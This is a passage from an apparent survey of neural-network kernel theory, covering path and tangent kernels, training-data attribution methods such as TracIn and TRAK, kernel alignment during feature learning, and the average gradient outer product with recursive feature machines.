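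One can fit new coefficients to the path kernel that do not depend on the query. This gives an ordinary kernel machine, though the theorem does not guarantee that it matches the network. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (Incudini, Grossi and colleagues, 2022) proposed this for quantum neural networks, which are adjustable quantum circuits. Its path kernel did better than the tangent kernel at separating noisy clusters where those at opposite corners share a label, a task that requires combining inputs nonlinearly. This suggests that the path kernel picks up useful structure during training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its features were there from the start.

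### An exact version for finite steps

Real training takes steps of finite size. Courtois and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for such steps, with an error on the order of the sum of the squared learning rates. If the learning rate η is constant and the total training time is fixed, this error shrinks in proportion to η.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed the error altogether. Within step s, let the weights move along the straight line θ_s(t) from θ_s to θ_{s+1}. The training gradients that determine the step stay fixed, while the query's gradient varies along the line. The change in the output is then exactly

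f_{s+1}(x) − f_s(x) = −η Σᵢ eᵢ,ₛ [∫₀¹ ∇f(x; θ_s(t)) dt] · ∇f(xᵢ; θ_s),

because integrating a function's gradient along a line gives the change in the function. Summing over the steps gives an ensemble of kernel machines, one per step, whose coefficients do not depend on the query.

The formula treats queries and training examples differently, which could again break symmetry. Bell and colleagues restore symmetry by tagging each input as a query or a training example and letting the feature map depend on the tag. A training image that is later used as a query therefore counts as a different input.

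The ensemble reduces to a single kernel machine if the loss derivatives stay constant during training. With cross-entropy loss, they do if we treat the log-probabilities of the classes as the network's output. The loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its derivative is −1 for that entry and 0 for the others throughout training. If we treat the raw scores as the output instead, the derivatives change and the reduction fails, as it does for squared error.

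For classifiers trained on cross-entropy, this answers the objection about query-dependent coefficients. The errors are now part of the kernel, which has an entry for each pair of classes. With two classes, the gradient of the correct class's log-probability is (1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the two scores, where p is the probability of the correct class. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 makes this factor 50 times smaller, so examples that the network already classifies confidently contribute little. The kernel stays symmetric because it treats the outputs for both inputs in the same way. The initial output must also be the same for every input, which Bell and colleagues ensure by setting the last layer to zero at the start.

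One test of the formula used a small ReLU network that separated three clusters in 100 dimensions. With 100 points per training step to approximate the integral, the kernel reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. Another test used a convolutional network on MNIST. Using one point per step, as in the earlier path-kernel approximation, gave a visibly poor match, while 200 points gave a close one. These experiments show that the computation is feasible for small networks and that the finite size of training steps matters. They are not evidence that the networks work by comparing examples, since the identity would hold for any differentiable model trained the same way.

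The kernel values did not follow Euclidean distance, and some training points near the class boundaries had unusually large weight. Bell and colleagues concluded that most contributions to a prediction reflect an overall change in the network's internal representation. This interpretation is almost the opposite of the one in the original theorem paper, although the two papers use nearly the same mathematics.

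They also note that the kernel is not unique. Moving the weights from θ_s to θ_{s+1} along a different route, such as one coordinate at a time, gives the same outputs but a different kernel. The credit each training example receives can therefore depend on a choice that does not affect the network.

### Mini-batches, momentum and Adam

Most networks train on small random batches of examples, often with an optimiser that modifies the gradient. Domingos sketched an extension to random batches and left other optimisers open. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, approximate training on random batches by a continuous random process and prove that

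E[f_T(x)] = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σᵢ E[∫ K_t(x, xᵢ) eᵢ(t) dt] + O(η).

Here N is the number of training examples, and E is the average over the random choice of batches. The result concerns the average prediction of many training runs, whereas the original theorem applies to each run. In the talk *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization*, Morel (2026) bounded how far a single run can differ from the average. The bound shrinks with the learning rate but grows exponentially with training time, so it may be very loose for long runs.

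Momentum carries part of each update into later ones, so the similarity measure instead compares the query's gradient at time t with the training example's gradient at an earlier time s, with a weight that decays as t − s grows. Adam also changes the measure, by rescaling the gradients, and its error term is larger, of order √η. The proofs assume smooth networks, which strictly excludes ReLU networks because their gradients jump when a unit switches on or off.

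In *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026), the same team calculated the terms of order η. One of them uses the similarity

∇f(x)ᵀ H ∇f(x'),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This is symmetric, but it is a kernel only where H has no negative eigenvalues, which a network's loss does not guarantee. With random batches there is a further term,

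(η/2) E[∫ Tr(∇²f(x) Σ_B) dt],

where ∇²f(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights and Σ_B is the covariance of the noise in the batch gradients. It is roughly inversely proportional to batch size when batches are small. Morel describes the higher-order terms as preserving the interpolation structure. That is fair for the term with H, but the noise term does not come from inner products between the query's gradient and those of the training examples. So even on average, part of a prediction lies outside the kernel sum, though this part is small if the learning rate is.

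### Does the formula limit extrapolation?

Domingos argued that his theorem helps explain why deep networks can fail on inputs unlike their training examples, since kernel methods do so too. Courtois and colleagues tested this idea by training networks to fill in a shape from its outline. A simple rule solves the task: scan each row from left to right and switch between "outside" and "inside" at each boundary pixel. One of the networks was a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes an image at several scales, trained on 10,000 shapes. The intersection of its output with the correct shapes was 99.8 per cent of their union. On a much more intricate shape this fell to 51 per cent, so the network had not learned the general rule.

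They took the failure as support for the view that networks only interpolate between known examples, although one of their own networks did learn the rule. That network worked on single rows of 128 pixels, and its structure could express the solution exactly. After training on rows with 10 boundary pixels, it had an error of about 10⁻⁷ on rows with 20. Success depended on details of the architecture. A width of 2 is enough to express the solution, but training found it reliably only at widths of 8 or more, and enlarging one of the filters prevented success at any width. A bigger network with extra layers had an error of about 10⁻³ on rows with 10 boundary pixels and 10⁻² on rows with 20.

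The path-kernel formula applies both to networks that extrapolate and to networks that do not, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The predictions of an ordinary kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel fade to a constant far from its training data, but those of a path-kernel machine need not, because a training example can share gradient directions with a query that is far away in pixel space.

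The formula does imply that training cannot change the output at a query whose gradient is perpendicular to those of all the training examples at every step. Guo and colleagues give a simple case in which the gradients partly overlap. They trained a six-unit ReLU network on the line y = 2x + 1, using inputs from 0 to 1.98. One unit was active only for inputs above 2, so it kept its initial weights throughout training and made predictions worse on test inputs in that range.

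They also give a general theorem that, after training, the remaining error lies almost entirely in functions with a kernel eigenvalue of zero. But their proof treats the training loss as an average over all possible inputs, and the conclusion can fail with a finite training set. For example, a Gaussian kernel has no zero eigenvalues, yet regression with it on n examples usually leaves some error, as the learning-curve formula in the previous section shows.

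In their test on printed digits, a network trained on handwritten MNIST digits classified 77 of 100 correctly, according to the table Morel presented. That is less of a failure than the word "extrapolation" suggests. Accuracy tended to be higher for digits whose printed and handwritten versions had similar gradients. This similarity is a useful diagnostic, but it comes from the trained network and itself needs explaining.

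Knowing the kernel may not reveal how a network solves a task. Courtois and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether the middle position of a 64-pixel row lay between two marked pixels. It learned from 1,024 examples and classified all 2,016 possible rows correctly. Under the normalised tangent kernel, the rows most similar to a given row were those that shared exactly one marked pixel with it. Beyond that, the researchers found it very hard to tell from the kernel how the network separated the classes.

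### Which examples moved a prediction?

The integral formula is most useful as a record of training. It splits the total change in each prediction during training into contributions from individual examples. If a network mislabels a photograph, one can use the formula to find the examples that pushed it towards the wrong label.

Garima Pruthi and colleagues at Google introduced a practical version, TracIn, in 2020. Storing the weights at every step is expensive, so TracIn uses a few saved checkpoints θ_k and computes

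Σ_k η_k ∇ℓ(x; θ_k) · ∇ℓ(xᵢ; θ_k),

where ℓ is the loss on one example and η_k is the learning rate. A positive score means that training on xᵢ tended to reduce the loss on x.

Such a score estimates what an example contributed in the actual run. This can be very different from how the predictions would change if the network were trained without that example, which is often more useful to know. Removing an example changes the errors on all the others, and therefore every later training step. If a training set contains two identical copies of an image, for instance, each gets half the credit for the predictions they support, but removing one changes almost nothing because the other's contribution grows to make up for it.

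Sung Min Park and colleagues at MIT published TRAK in 2023 to address this second question. TRAK approximates the trained network by a linear model in its gradients at the final weights, so it uses the after-training kernel instead of the path kernel. Random projections make the gradients short enough to store, and a matrix inverse corrects for overlap between examples, much as in kernel ridge regression. The team tested TRAK by retraining networks on random subsets of the data and comparing the actual changes in output with its predictions. TRAK predicted these changes much better than TracIn did, especially when it averaged over several trained networks.

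Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom reported in 2025 that existing methods' estimates often correlated only weakly with the results of retraining. Their method, MAGIC, differentiates through the whole training run, so it includes each example's effect on later steps. It predicted the effect of removing small sets of examples almost perfectly, but analysing each prediction takes computation on the scale of a training run. TracIn and TRAK take less computation, so one can still use them to find candidate examples and then check their importance by retraining.

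Even a perfect attribution identifies examples, not the properties they share. If a network calls a dog a husky because of snow in the picture, the most influential examples may well be huskies in snow, but they would not show whether the fur or the snow mattered. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit when they apply the formula to image generators that get stuck producing a few kinds of picture. The kernel describes how a preference for those pictures spreads from some inputs to others, but the formula alone does not explain why the preference arose.

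## How does the kernel change during training, and what does the change buy?

Outside the lazy regime, the tangent kernel changes as a network trains. A model with only three weights shows how training can turn a poor kernel for a task into a better one.

### A kernel that learns a direction

Take the model f(x) = a(w·x) from the section on lazy training, whose tangent kernel is xᵀMx' with M = a²I + wwᵀ. Let the input x have two independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the correct label be the first coordinate, x₁. The second coordinate is irrelevant. Under gradient flow on half the mean squared error, the weights obey

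da/dt = w·(e₁ − aw) and dw/dt = a(e₁ − aw), where e₁ = (1, 0).

Suppose training starts from a = 0.01 and w = (0, 0.01), so w points along the irrelevant axis. While the weights are small, the terms in aw are negligible, so a grows as 0.01 cosh t and w₁ as 0.01 sinh t, while w₂ stays near 0.01. As w₁ grows, w turns towards the first axis.

| Time | Angle between w and first axis | Weight of x₁ relative to x₂ in squared distance | Coefficient of x₁ in the output |
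|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 40° | 1.1 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 6° | 1.97 | 0.01 |
| 5.3 | under 1° | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| End | 0° | 2 | 1 |

Training ends with a = 1, w = (1, 0) and M = diag(2, 1), so the relevant direction now counts double, as the irrelevant one did at the start.

Fitting a new regression with each kernel to one example, the input (1, 1) with label 1, shows how much this change helps. The initial tangent kernel gives the prediction (x₁ + 2x₂)/3, with a mean squared error of 0.89. The final tangent kernel gives (2x₁ + x₂)/3, with an error of 0.22. The hidden unit's representation kernel, (w·x)(w·x'), ends as x₁x₁' and gives exactly x₁. The tangent kernel does not become this selective because it also measures how the output would respond to changes in w, which can point in any direction.

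### Measuring alignment

Kernel alignment puts a number on the improvement. For a Gram matrix K and a list of labels y it is

A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ · yᵀy),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Alignment does not depend on the kernel's overall size. It lies between 0 and 1, and reaches 1 only when K is proportional to yyᵀ, the table of products of labels.

With many training examples, the tangent kernel's alignment in the three-weight model rises from 0.45 to 0.89, while the representation kernel's ends at 1. The gap between the two kernels is much larger in high dimension. If the input had 100 coordinates, the final tangent kernel would still count x₁ only twice as much as any other coordinate, and its alignment would be about 0.2 because the other 99 coordinates together outweigh x₁. Depth narrows the gap. Atanasov and colleagues derived the final tangent kernel of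 a network with L linear layers trained from small weights, and it counts the relevant direction L times as much as any other. With ten layers and 100 coordinates, alignment would be about 0.7.

### How fast real kernels change

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues measured how the kernel changes in ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained the network normally for some number of epochs (passes through the training set), then replaced it with its linear approximation at the current weights and trained that. Training the approximation amounts to learning with the tangent kernel frozen at the moment of the switch.

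Freezing the kernel after three or four epochs instead of at the start cut the error by at least two thirds. A kernel frozen after 30 to 90 epochs did about as well as the full 200 epochs of ordinary training. These scores somewhat overstate how good the kernel is, because the linear model starts from what the network has already learned, and Fort and colleagues stopped training it at the point with the lowest test error.

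They also tracked how quickly the Gram matrix changed direction, ignoring its size. The direction changed fast in the first few epochs and then at a slow, steady rate. The slowdown also appeared when the learning rate was constant, so the usual cuts in the learning rate were not its only cause.

Chance strongly influences the fast phase. Fort and colleagues copied a network partway through training and trained the copies on different random batches. Copies made in the first two or three epochs ended up in separate low-error regions of weight space, while later copies ended up in the same region. The later the split, the more similar the copies' final kernels were. So the data and architecture do not fully determine which kernel a network learns.

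Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, computed the after-training kernel (the tangent kernel at the final weights) and fitted a new support vector machine with it, without starting from the network's own predictions. The tasks were to tell 3 from 8 and 5 from 6 on MNIST, and cats from dogs on CIFAR-10. One network was fully connected with four hidden layers, the other was a small convolutional network, and each had about 100,000 weights. Long averaged every result over ten runs.

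The support vector machine was far more accurate with the kernel taken after training than with the initial kernel, both on MNIST with the fully connected network and on cats and dogs with the convolutional one. Most of the gain came within a few epochs. For much of training, the support vector machine also had a lower test error than the network that supplied its kernel, although the network eventually caught up. The learned features could therefore support better predictions than the network was making at the time.

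The convolutional network on MNIST was an exception, because its initial kernel was already good. This is consistent with the point in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) that when the initial kernel is poorly aligned with the task, a changing kernel can let a network learn from far fewer examples.

Long also found that, in most cases, training made the features more stable when an image moved by one pixel, turned by about 14 degrees or grew slightly. Training on randomly shifted and rotated images did not generally increase this stability, although it is known to improve accuracy. For the convolutional networks, training made the kernel more sensitive to swapping two opposite quarters of the image, which leaves the fine texture mostly intact but destroys the overall shape.

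Long found that higher learning rates gave better kernels, even among networks trained to the same training loss. In Fort and colleagues' experiments, after the first few epochs, frozen kernels did about as well as ordinary training at a very low learning rate, but for some time they did worse than training at the usual rate. Both results suggest that large steps improve the kernel in ways that small steps do not.

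*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, the study from the first section that predicted the critical temperatures of superconductors, describes a learned kernel in more detail. Two dimensions capture 92 per cent of the variation in the learned distances among the compounds. CeCoIn₅ and YbRh₂Si₂ were close in the kernel even though they share no elements and the network was trained only on compositions and critical temperatures. Their electrons behave in a similar unusual way. Nearby compounds could still differ by about 20 kelvin in critical temperature, so closeness in the kernel did not just reflect similar critical temperatures.

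### Alignment layer by layer

Canatar and Pehlevan (2022), in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the representation kernels of successive layers. They trained an 11-layer convolutional ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 48 combinations of settings and kept the 36 networks that exceeded 95 per cent training accuracy. They used a centred form of alignment, which ignores any constant added to all similarities.

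Alignment with the labels rose from early layers to late ones, on both training and test images, while alignment with the raw pixels fell. The tangent kernel also became more aligned with the labels during training.

The 36 networks had test accuracies from 58.2 to 94.7 per cent. Alignment averaged over the layers correlated with test accuracy at 0.92 when measured on test images and 0.83 when measured on training images. But one network had nearly perfect alignment in its last two layers and a test accuracy of only 75.2 per cent. This can happen because neural collapse produces near-perfect alignment on the training set whether or not the network can classify new images. Momentum was also strongly associated with alignment on training images, but much less strongly with test accuracy.

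### Silent alignment

In the three-weight model, the kernel reaches almost its final shape at time 3, when the output is still about 1 per cent of the target. Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment, because the features change while the loss hardly does. From then on, the kernel changes only in size, K_t = g(t)K_∞, and the outputs on the training examples follow

du/dt = −g(t) K_∞(u − y).

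This is the fixed-kernel equation from the section on lazy training, except that time runs at rate g(t). Training therefore ends at ordinary kernel regression with K_∞, the kernel after training, even though the network has learned features. What happened before alignment changes the final prediction only by a term of order σ^L, where σ is the size of the initial weights and L is the number of layers.

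Starting from smaller weights widens the gap between the two phases. If the initial weights in the example are ten times smaller, w still turns to within 6 degrees of the first axis by time 3, but the output reaches half its final value at time 7.6 instead of 5.3.

Atanasov and colleagues observed the effect in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 MNIST images of zeros and ones, whitened to equalise their variance across directions. Alignment settled at about time 50, before the loss began to fall at about time 300. Regression with the final kernel closely matched the network's predictions on test images, but regression with the initial kernel did not. A deeper convolutional network trained with Adam on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images behaved similarly.

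Unwhitened data can break the effect. Suppose the second coordinate in the three-weight model has variance 4 and the target is x₁ + x₂. Early in training, w moves in the direction (1, 4), at 76 degrees to the first axis, because high-variance inputs contribute more to the gradient. The solution requires the direction (1, 1), at 45 degrees. So w has to turn back while the loss is falling, which changes the kernel's shape. Linear networks still learn the same function as regression with their final kernel, for a different reason, but ReLU networks may not.

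On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the after-training kernel matched the network less closely as the researchers whitened the data less, but it still predicted the network's outputs much better than the initial kernel did.

With several outputs, silent alignment also requires the slowest direction to align before the network has learned the fastest one. In a two-layer linear network, a direction of strength s aligns at about time 1/s, and the network learns it at about (1/s) log(s/σ²). With strengths of 1 and 0.2 and σ = 0.01, the weak direction aligns at about time 5 and the network learns the strong one at about 9, so the phases are barely separate. Ordinary photographs have very unequal variances and many classes, so exact silent alignment is probably rare outside such experiments. The slow, steady change that Fort and colleagues measured late in training also suggests this.

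### Weight decay and the final kernel

Weight decay can also make a network match its after-training kernel, whatever path the weights took. Suppose that training minimises the loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖² and comes to rest. The gradient is then zero, so

λθ = −Σᵢ eᵢ ∇f(xᵢ).

For a ReLU network with D layers and no biases, ∇f(x)·θ = D·f(x), as in the previous section. Taking the inner product of the equation with ∇f(x) gives

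f(x) = −(1/λD) Σᵢ eᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where K is the after-training kernel. The coefficients do not depend on the query. With squared loss, solving for the errors eᵢ turns this into

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λD·I)⁻¹ y,

which is exactly kernel ridge regression with penalty λD.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, derived the corresponding result for infinitely wide networks in the feature-learning regime. They tested it on a network with 5,000 hidden units and 300 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Regression with the final kernel matched the network's test predictions well when training used weight decay, but differed clearly from them when it did not. Silent alignment therefore cannot have been complete in the network trained without weight decay.

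This result fully supports the claim that a kernel reproduces the network's predictions. It gives little support to the claim that the kernel explains the features, because the equation holds at every stationary point of training, good or bad, and uses a kernel that can be computed only after training.

### Theories that predict the learned kernel

A theory of feature learning would have to calculate the final kernel before training. This is hard because the kernel determines how the errors shrink, the errors determine how the hidden units change, and the hidden units determine the kernel.

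Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, solved this circular problem for infinitely wide networks. Their theory uses two kernels per layer. Φ^ℓ is the representation kernel of layer ℓ, and G^ℓ is the inner product of the gradients that reach that layer from the output. The tangent kernel is

K(x, x') = Σ_ℓ G^(ℓ+1)(x, x') Φ^ℓ(x, x').

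In the infinite-width limit, the units of a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution. The kernels determine this distribution, and averaging over it gives the kernels back. The calculation starts with a guess for the kernels, samples units from the resulting distribution, recomputes the kernels from the sample, and repeats until the kernels stop changing.

In Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory, the parameter γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. Each unit's input is a random part, set by the initial weights, plus γ₀ times the accumulated effect of training. At γ₀ = 0, the kernel stays fixed. At larger values, the theory's solutions matched the kernels and losses of finite networks in cases where simpler approximations failed.

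Because units at one time depend on errors at earlier times, the calculation needs kernel values for every pair of examples and every pair of times. With 1,000 examples and 100 time points, each kernel is a table of ten billion entries.

Lauditi and colleagues avoid the history by calculating only the end state. In one version, they add random noise to training, so that the weights settle into a stable distribution. For squared loss, the final representation kernels minimise an expression that contains the term

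(γ₀²/2) yᵀ(I/β + Φ/λ)⁻¹ y,

where Φ is the last hidden layer's kernel, 1/β is the noise level and λ is the strength of weight decay. The term is small when Φ has large eigenvalues along the labels, so minimising it pulls the kernel into alignment. The other terms hold the kernels close to those of a random network. At γ₀ = 0 the labels drop out, which leaves the lazy kernel. On benchmark data, the adapted kernels had lower test losses than the lazy ones.

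These theories derive the kernel from the architecture, the data and the training rule, instead of measuring it after training. But they represent the data as a table of similarities and labels, and they usually need a numerical calculation to find the kernel. This calculation predicts which similarities will emerge, but often gives no simple reason for them.

### Why a fixed kernel needs more examples

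The value of a changing kernel is clearest in single-index models, where the target y = g(w*·x) depends on the high-dimensional input x only along one direction, the unit vector w*. A fully connected network's initial kernel treats all directions alike, so it cannot favour w*.

The conservation law from the first section shows how many examples this requires. After n examples, the learnabilities of all independent functions add up to at most n. If the inputs lie evenly on a sphere and the kernel treats all directions alike, every independent cubic pattern has the same learnability. In 100 dimensions there are 171,600 such patterns, so learning any one of them halfway takes at least 85,800 examples. In 1,000 dimensions there are about 167 million patterns, and the minimum rises to about 84 million examples.

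The number of patterns of degree k grows roughly as d^k, where d is the dimension. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) draws on work by Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues to state the general rule that, with about d^ℓ examples, such a kernel recovers at most the part of the target that a polynomial of degree ℓ can describe.

A network that trains its hidden layer can find the direction w* first, which leaves only a curve in one variable to fit. From small initial weights, the first gradient step moves each hidden unit's weights along the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training examples. For normally distributed inputs, this average equals μ₁w* plus noise, where μ₁ is the average slope of g. If the labels have variance 1, the noise has length about √(d/n). With μ₁ = 0.5 and 100 examples per dimension, the average points within about 11 degrees of w*. In 1,000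 dimensions that takes 100,000 examples, whereas a fixed kernel needs 84 million to learn half of a cubic pattern.

Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, calculated how such a step changes the kernel. Starting from a kernel k₀, one large gradient step gives approximately

k₁(x, x') = k₀(Γ^½x, Γ^½x'), with Γ = A·I + B·w*w*ᵀ.

The new kernel is the old one with a Mahalanobis metric that stretches space along w*, much as diag(2, 1) stretches the first axis in two dimensions. With step size η, the stretch B scales as η²/d, so as the dimension d grows, B stays constant if η = √d and grows as √d if η = d^(3/4).

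Stretching the inputs changes the kernel's nonlinear terms as well as its linear part. In the kernel (xᵀΓx')³, for example, increasing squared distances along w* tenfold multiplies the term for the cube of w*·x by 1,000. Lobo and colleagues also found that the step changes the eigenfunctions as well as the eigenvalues, mixing some of the leading eigenfunctions with a quadratic function of w*·x. The next section covers whether one formula, the average gradient outer product, gives the learned metric in real networks.

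The argument requires μ₁ to be nonzero. If g(z) = z² − 1, positive and negative inputs cancel, so the average of yx is zero apart from noise and the first step doesn't find the direction. Targets that depend on several directions can be easier to learn if learning one part helps find the next. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues studied staircase functions with this property, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term adds one coordinate. Alex Damian and colleagues showed that gradient descent can also learn the relevant directions for polynomials that depend on only a few.

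Similar sample counts appear when a model with fixed weights learns from examples in its prompt. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two small attention models. One applies a fixed nonlinear feature map to each input and then combines the examples. The other first combines the raw examples to estimate the direction the target depends on, and then applies a learned nonlinear function. The first model needs on the order of d^k examples to recover the degree-k part of the target, while the second needs only on the order of d examples to recover all parts at once.

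### An advantage for every distribution of inputs

The separations above assume a particular distribution of inputs, such as a normal distribution. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) settled an open question by proving that learned features can have an advantage over fixed ones for every distribution.

The labels in his theorem follow a logical rule with m clauses. Each clause covers its own block of m² bits and holds if certain bits in the block have prescribed values. The label is +1 if at least one clause holds. A two-layer ReLU network learns any such rule in two stages. First, a single noisy gradient step on the hidden layer turns some units into counters of particular bits. Then training the output layer combines the counters.

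For a fixed error, the total resources the network needs are at most exp(O(m^(2/3) log² m)). A fixed feature map needs at least 2^(cm) entries, for some constant c > 0, if linear classifiers on it are to represent all these rules. The bound for the feature map eventually grows much faster, but perhaps only for enormous inputs. If all the constants were 1, the network's bound would become the smaller one only when m exceeded about a hundred million. The network also has a separate group of hidden units for each block, so its design already specifies which bits belong together. The theorem proves that the advantage exists but does not estimate its size for photographs.

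Some rules probably can't be learned efficiently by either kernel methods or standard gradient training. To learn parity over d bits, a kernel method needs a feature map whose size grows exponentially with d. Barzilai notes that researchers strongly believe the computation needed for standard gradient training grows similarly, although ordinary linear algebra solves the problem quickly.

### Effective dimension

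A learned kernel can also reduce overfitting, by leaving fewer directions in which noise in the labels can affect the predictions. For a kernel whose Gram matrix, divided by the number of examples, has eigenvalues μⱼ, a standard measure of this is the effective dimension

Σⱼ (μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ))²,

where λ is the ridge penalty. If there are 100 eigenvalues of 1 and λ = 0.1, the effective dimension is about 83. If training concentrates the same total in one eigenvalue of 100, it falls to about 1.

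*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on overfitting that uses a version of this quantity at the trained weights, whereas earlier analyses had typically used the initial kernel. The expected gap between test and training error is at most of order √(D/n), where D is the effective dimension, so it can be small even for a network with far more weights than examples. The test error is measured on new noisy labels for the same inputs, which is an easier test than classifying new images. The bound also takes the trained features as given, so it explains why a compact kernel helps but not why training produces one.

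### When feature learning hurts

Stronger feature learning is not always better. In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) varied the strength of feature learning in four image networks by multiplying the output by a constant c and dividing the learning rate by c. A smaller c makes the weights move further, which strengthens feature learning. They trained every network to more than 99 per cent training accuracy, tried many learning rates and averaged over three runs.

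On CIFAR-100, all four networks were most accurate at an intermediate strength of feature learning. In one of them, the best accuracy rose from 53.57 per cent at the default c = 1 to 59.76 per cent at c = 1/16, where feature learning is stronger, and fell again when c was smaller still. In a further test on synthetic pictures of dogs, choosing the right strength mattered more when the pictures varied in more independent ways.

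Yeom and colleagues attribute the decline to over-alignment. When feature learning is strong, the hidden units turn early in training towards a few directions that depend on the particular training examples. A kernel that stretches the wrong direction can be worse than one that treats all directions alike. In the single-index calculation, suppose the label is x₁ itself and there are 100 examples in 100 dimensions. The noise in the average of yx is then about as long as the signal, so the hidden units first turn to a direction about 45 degrees from the correct one. With 10,000 examples, the angle is about 6 degrees.

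Their proof covers two-layer ReLU networks that separate two noisy clusters. The bound on test error has an over-alignment term, which grows as feature learning gets stronger, and an overfitting term, which shrinks. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for kernel ridge regression with a kernel taken after one step of learning. The learned kernel makes predictions more accurate on average over possible training sets, but also more sensitive to the particular training set used.

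A fixed feature map can also have an advantage on tasks the model has already seen. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, the model with fixed features had the lower error on these tasks when there were few different tasks and plenty of training data. Its feature space has many more dimensions than the raw inputs, which leaves more room to memorise individual tasks.

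## Can the learned metric be written as a formula?

In the previous section's single-index calculation, one large gradient step gave the initial kernel a Mahalanobis metric stretched along the relevant direction. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a formula for such a metric that should hold in every layer of a trained network, and built a kernel method on it. The 2024 *Science* version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, extended the claim from fully connected networks to convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformer-based language models. This is the strongest claim of any kernel account because it covers the features themselves as well as the predictions.

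### The average gradient outer product

The formula uses a model's sensitivity to its inputs. For a function f with one output and training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the matrix

A = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

Here ∇f is the gradient with respect to the input, not with respect to the weights as in the tangent kernel. If the model has several outputs, A is the sum of their matrices. For any unit vector z, zᵀAz is the average squared rate at which f changes along z. The eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction in which small changes to the input change the output most, on average.

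Take f(x) = x₁x₂, with many input coordinates that are independent and standard normal. The gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0, …, 0), so its outer product has x₂² and x₁² on the diagonal, x₁x₂ next to them, and zeros elsewhere. The squares average 1 and the product averages 0, which gives

A = diag(1, 1, 0, …, 0).

As the matrix of a Mahalanobis metric, A gives the squared distance (x₁ − x₁')² + (x₂ − x₂')² and ignores every other coordinate. This would greatly help a kernel method. With 100 coordinates, the kernel (xᵀx')² has 5,050 different products of coordinates as features, whereas (xᵀAx')² has three: x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂².

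However, the AGOP does not determine the function. For example, (x₁² + x₂²)/2 has the gradient (x₁, x₂, 0, …, 0) and therefore the same AGOP as x₁x₂. The AGOP narrows the set of candidate functions, but kernel regression still has to fit the function itself.

### The neural feature ansatz

Before its nonlinearity, a layer with weight matrix W applies a Mahalanobis metric to its input h, with the weight Gram matrix WᵀW in the role of M. The neural feature ansatz is the empirical rule that after training

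WᵀW ∝ Aˢ,

where A is the AGOP of the rest of the network, with gradients taken with respect to the layer's input h. The 2022 paper states the rule with s = 1. Later work mostly uses s = 1/2, and Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that in a class of linear networks the right power for the first layer is one over the number of layers.

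To test the rule, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the entries of WᵀW and those of the AGOP was above 0.85. As a control, they compared WᵀW after training with WᵀW before training, and these correlations were consistently lower. Two choices in the set-up favoured the rule: starting the first layer's weights near zero, and subtracting the initial weights from the final ones before computing WᵀW.

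On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the first-layer correlation was between 0.970 and 0.998 for four tasks, including recognising a smile and a necktie. The correlation was lower in deeper layers, though still above 0.78 in the example the paper shows.

One of their experiments used the AGOP to find out what a network relied on. A network that detected lipstick with 90.79 per cent accuracy was most sensitive to the pixels around the eyes. Giving every test face the same lips reduced accuracy by only 3.66 per cent, while giving every face the same eyes reduced it by 27.22 per cent. This diagnosis is useful, but it would work just as well if the ansatz were false, because the AGOP comes directly from the network's outputs.

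### A kernel method that learns its own metric

Nothing in the AGOP is specific to networks, so one can also compute it for a kernel machine. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this to build the recursive feature machine (RFM):

1. Start with M = I, so that distance is ordinary Euclidean distance.
2. Fit kernel ridge regression with a kernel that uses M, such as K_M(x, x') = exp(−γ‖x − x'‖_M), where ‖x − x'‖_M is the Mahalanobis distance.
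3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function over the training inputs, and replace M by Aˢ.
4. Go back to step 2, usually for no more than ten rounds, and keep the round with the best accuracy on held-out data.

The method has no hidden layers and does not use backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing a network's gradients.

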